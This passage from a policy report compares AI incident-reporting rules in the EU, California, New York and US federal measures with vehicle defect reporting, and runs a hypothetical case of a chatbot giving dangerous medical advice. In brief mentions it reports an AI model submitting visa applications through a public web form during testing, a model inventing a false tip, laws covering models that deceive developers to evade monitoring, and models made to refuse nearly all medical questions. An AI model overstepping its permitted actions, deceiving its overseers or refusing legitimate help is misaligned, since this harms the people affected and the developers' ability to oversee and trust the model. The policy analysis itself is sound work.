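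A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had criticised many of these terms as vague.

In draft guidance, the European Commission counted misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. By that standard, phantom braking would be a malfunction, but it would count as a serious incident only if it caused harm.

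The other duty applies to companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That could matter to a company in the position of Honda, which removed the words "issues" and "unexpected" from a dealer bulletin while it faced an investigation and a lawsuit.

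*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A company that signs this voluntary code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

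According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, the reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the corrective action and a root-cause analysis. This is close to what a carmaker puts in a recall report. The company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also watch news stories, research and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

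Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, but the underlying duty still applies to them. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### California and New York

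The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
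- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk must involve the possible death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime like theft without meaningful oversight.

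If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This shorter deadline applies only to incidents in the four defined categories, so a dangerous fault outside them has no deadline.

Members of the public can use the same reporting system as companies. The office must review companies' reports but only "may" review the public's. Nobody can obtain individual reports through a public-records request, though from 2027 the office will produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The law requires only four things on the form: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event arose from the developer's internal use. It does not require the model version, the number of people affected, the cause or the repair.

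A company with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the fine doesn't apply to them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services and will be confidential too, with yearly summaries from 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

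New York's reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. This improves on the vehicle rules because a company couldn't gain time by putting off its decision. Zoox finished repairing its robotaxis in November 2024 but didn't decide until the following March that a recall was due, and it still met the vehicle rules' five-day deadline, which runs from that decision.

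Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least roughly as strict.

### Federal measures

No federal statute yet requires developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. In June 2026, two House members released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). According to EY, it would require frontier developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

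On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to put controls on their most capable models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and send the results to an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company could honour the whole accord without telling anyone outside the company, except its auditor, about a particular incident.

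Nine days later, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The next day, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

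Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the announcement the task force's first "action". A week after the announcement, the task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

That same month, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The ninth is "Notify Government". A company that read both documents could reasonably be unsure whether it had a legal duty to report.

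The practices have the broadest trigger of any of these measures. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards, whether or not this affects anyone outside. They define a near-miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The visa applications and the false tip would probably both count as control incidents.

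On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The guidance may encourage companies to keep better records of incidents, but it doesn't require them to report incidents.

| Measure | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
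| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious harm | Up to 15 days | National authority | Complain about breaches of the Act, but not read the reports |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Maker of a model with systemic risk | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Report to the company |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Four kinds of critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | File reports; see a yearly summary |
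| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developer | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Department of Financial Services | File reports; see a yearly summary |
| Federal task force statement | All AI companies | Security incidents | None reported | Federal government | No channel reported |
| Federal key practices, voluntary | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Control incidents and near-misses | No legal deadline | Affected parties and government | Affected outsiders can report to the company |
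| White House accord, voluntary | Six companies | Problems that controls or audits find | None | The company's board | Nothing |

### A thousand dangerous answers a day

Suppose a company updates a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day. After the update, the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, such as telling someone to stop taking a drug they need. That is about 1,000 conversations a day, and nobody has yet traced a death to them. In 26 days, these conversations would outnumber the 25,900 reports that Tesla and NHTSA collected over several years.

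Suppose the company's own reviewers find the pattern on day 5, and the company withdraws the update on day 6. On day 200 it learns from a lawyer's letter that one user was seriously harmed, and on day 230 it learns that another died.

| Measure | Day 5: the company finds the pattern | Day 200: it learns of a serious injury | Day 230: it learns of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because an ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk | No | No |
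| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Probably not | Report by day 215 | Report by day 240 |
| California SB 53 | No | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Federal task force statement | Probably not, because this isn't a security incident | Probably not | Probably not |
| Federal key practices | No, because the model answered a question and took no uninstructed action | No | No |
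| White House accord | Perhaps to the board, with no deadline | Perhaps to the board | Perhaps to the board |

About 6,000 people would have received the advice, and the company would not have to report it to a regulator for seven months. If neither the injured user's lawyer nor the dead user's family had contacted the company, it would never have to report it. The company could fix the fault without publishing a reason, as Tesla did with its updates in early 2022.

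The state laws would not apply even if 60 users had died. Those deaths would come from 60 separate conversations rather than a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the list of model behaviors that can create a catastrophic risk. A lawyer could try to call it "loss of control", which neither law defines, but a chatbot that answers a medical question badly is still doing the job its developer gave it.

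The European rules are less clear about day 5. If one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the company could expect an injury about every ten days without knowing who was hurt. The code covers cases where a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused a harm. It isn't clear whether this includes a harm inferred only from a rate. A cautious company would report it, but one that waited for a named victim would have a plausible defence.

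### Reporting before anyone is hurt

None of the 25,900 Tesla reports involved a known crash, injury or death, so a rule that required reports only after serious harm would have produced none. This is arguably the right result, since NHTSA eventually closed the case because the hazard seemed low, and regulators with limited staff should hear about deaths first.

However, NHTSA could judge the hazard only because it had thousands of harmless events to examine. The Waymo case is a clearer argument against waiting for serious harm. The cars had hit nobody when they began passing stopped school buses, but the first serious harm could easily have been a child's death.

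Requiring a report for every dangerous answer would be the opposite mistake. One fault in one chatbot could produce 1,000 reports a day, and the office receiving them would learn little from the second day's reports. A company could instead file one report for each fault, with an estimate of how many people the fault had affected.

Such a rule still needs a trigger, and the vehicle rules offer one. As NHTSA told Tesla in 2021, a manufacturer that fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air update must also file a recall. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a company withdrew or changed a model because its behaviour could seriously hurt someone. It would be hard for the company to claim it didn't know about a change it had made itself. In the hypothetical, the rule would require a report within days of day 6.

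Companies could avoid the rule by not calling a change a safety repair, or by folding it into the next routine update. A duty that depends on what a company knows also rewards companies that don't look for problems, much as carmakers with poor telemetry report fewer crashes under the Standing General Order. So the rule would work only alongside a duty to monitor. The European code partly does this by requiring signatories to watch outside sources.

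### Complaints from users, and the logs behind them

Owner complaints exposed the braking faults in Hondas and Teslas, partly because anyone can file a complaint about any safety problem and search those already filed. California and New York also let anyone report AI incidents, but only critical safety incidents, and the public can't search the reports. Someone who received dangerous medical advice from an AI couldn't file a report, and a researcher couldn't check whether 50 others had received the same advice.

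A chatbot user would in one way be a better witness than a driver, because the user can attach the whole conversation to a report. But the user may not realise that the chatbot's advice was dangerous.

Publicity would also distort the numbers, probably more than it did for cars. News of the Honda investigation increased complaints roughly 25-fold in under two weeks, and far more people use chatbots than own any one model of car. As with cars, a regulator could reduce the problem by recording the date of each conversation as well as the date of the complaint.

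Complaints alone would still not show how often failures occur. NHTSA got its best data by ordering Cruise to search its logs for hard braking, including events nobody had reported. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models. SB 53 does not let California's Office of Emergency Services compel companies to answer questions. New York will at least require large developers to name a contact for the regulator's inquiries.

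Searching for dangerous advice is harder than searching for braking above 0.4 g, but feasible. Suppose software screens all 100 million conversations each day, catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000.

| | Conversations per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 1,000 | 900 |
| No dangerous advice | About 100 million | About 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 12 would be correct, for the same reason that most braking by an oversensitive car is unnecessary. But a reviewer who read 100 flagged conversations would find about eight dangerous ones, enough to reveal a pattern.

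The company might not need to read the flagged conversations to know that something had changed. Before the update, the software would have flagged about 10,000 conversations a day, and chance alone would seldom move that number by more than about 200. A jump of 900 on the day of a release would stand out. The number would also vary with the day of the week and the news, so a company would do better to release the update to half its users first and compare the two halves.

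### Checking the repair

Neither state law requires a company to describe its repair or prove that it worked. The European code calls for a company to report its corrective action, but the company remains the main source of evidence. Under the White House accord, an outside auditor assesses the company's controls and reports to its board.

An auditor could check the hypothetical repair more easily than NHTSA can check a repair to a car, by sending the same questions to the old and new versions of the model. If the questions elicited the dangerous advice one time in ten, an unrepaired model would have only about a 0.003% chance of passing 100 attempts (0.9<sup>100</sup>). With ordinary conversations chosen at random, the auditor would need about 300,000 without the dangerous advice to show that the rate was below one in 100,000.

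The auditor would also need to count both useful and dangerous answers. A company could stop its model giving dangerous medical advice by making it refuse nearly all medical questions, just as a carmaker can reduce false braking by making a car brake less readily. Some of those refusals would hurt people too, for instance if the model no longer told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

### Three proposals

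The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025. It lists 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, on subjects such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The OECD also separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so its terms can cover near-misses like phantom braking.

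A common form would help most with comparing counts. In the Waymo case, the company, two school districts and NHTSA published totals that nobody could reconcile, because each had counted something different. The framework doesn't require any company to report, though governments can build it into rules that do. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes an effort to align EU reporting with the framework. The OECD's separate incident monitor draws on news reports, so publicity affects it as much as it affects NHTSA's complaint file.

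In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and identified seven choices a government has to make when designing one. These include who files reports and who receives them, whether to count near-misses, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives.

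Their work is most relevant to reporting thresholds. A government can make reports of serious harm compulsory while keeping a voluntary channel for milder events, and the two kinds of report can go to different agencies. US aviation has long worked this way. Pilots can report their own near-misses in confidence to NASA, which can't fine them or take away their licences. A similar channel might have prompted reports from the OpenAI testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. It would be less likely to produce a report from the hypothetical company, whose lawyers might see no benefit in volunteering evidence that 6,000 people had received dangerous advice.

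In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose three measures to help outsiders who look for faults in AI systems: standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept them and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a central body that passes each report to everyone it concerns. The central body matters because models from different companies often share a weakness. In the driving cases, NHTSA had to open separate investigations to learn about hard braking by Cruise and Zoox vehicles.

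Their proposal best meets the need for outside checks and doesn't depend on harm having occurred, but it is weaker at finding rare faults. A researcher who held 10,000 ordinary conversations with the hypothetical chatbot would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the dangerous advice even once. Researchers would do much better if they could start from users' complaints, but they can't while those complaints go only to companies or into confidential files.

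### From self-driving cars to other AI

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that the lessons of driving apply to AI in general. She gave phantom braking as an example of a hard-to-predict failure, citing the 758 complaints in NHTSA's first letter to Tesla. Cummings reasoned that language models and self-driving cars both make statistical guesses from past data, without understanding the situation as a person would. Automation therefore moves human error from the driver to the people who write and train the software. Because the world changes, a company also has to keep maintaining a system after its release.

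The evidence from phantom braking is the weak point, because the public record seldom shows that a learned component was to blame, although Cummings treated it as a failure of AI. Nissan blamed radar and its software, Tesla blamed a communication fault in FSD Beta 10.3, and nobody has published a cause for the Model 3 and Model Y. These cases support the claim that complex software fails in unexpected ways, which was already true before neural networks.

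Her comparison of how the systems work is also out of date. A car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, while a language model can often work through a problem in steps, look up a source and check its answer before giving it, and models have become much better at this since 2023. But their failures are still hard to foresee, as the invented murder tip shows, and two of the three chatbot and agent faults described earlier came from changes a company made after release. Her points about unpredictability and maintenance are therefore better supported than her explanation of them.

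A more basic objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed function. Everyone agrees that a car shouldn't brake hard on an empty road, but there is no such agreement about what a chatbot should answer, and advice that would endanger one patient may be right for another. This makes a fault very hard to define for the model as a whole, though easier for a particular use. Doctors could write down which answers about common drugs are dangerous, and a regulator could start with a short list of such failures without defining good behaviour in general.

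General-purpose AI also has no equivalent of mileage. One conversation may be a single question and another an agent's full day of work, so a rate per conversation can mislead. Investigators had a similar problem with Waymo, where the number of stopped buses a car had encountered was more useful than the miles it had driven. If 5% of the hypothetical conversations are about health, the fault affects one medical conversation in 5,000. That rate better measures the danger to someone who asks a medical question, and the company could calculate it from its own records.

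Those records are private, however, and medical conversations are among the most private. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers when users complained about Claude's answers in 2025. Some business customers also arrange for an AI company to keep no record of their conversations. With automated screening, people read fewer conversations, but many users wouldn't want a program to examine their medical questions for a regulator either. A regulator could limit the intrusion by asking for totals and a small sample with names removed.

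Regulators may be able to demand more than the driving cases suggest when a model runs on a company's own computers. The company can log every use, knows which version gave each answer, and can replace the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If NHTSA could expect Cruise to search 19 months of driving data, a regulator could reasonably expect at least as much of a company that keeps its logs in one place. But replacing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. A user may have acted on its advice, and the State Department had the 20 visa applications regardless of what Anthropic did next.

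None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no logs from other people's computers and no way to replace their copies. It can publish a corrected version, but users may never install it, and some will have altered the original. Honda has a similar problem with old cars that have changed hands, but it can write to the registered owners, while an open-weight developer has no such list. SB 53 still requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving these models, but the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen. Regulators would depend on complaints, outside researchers and the businesses that run the copies.
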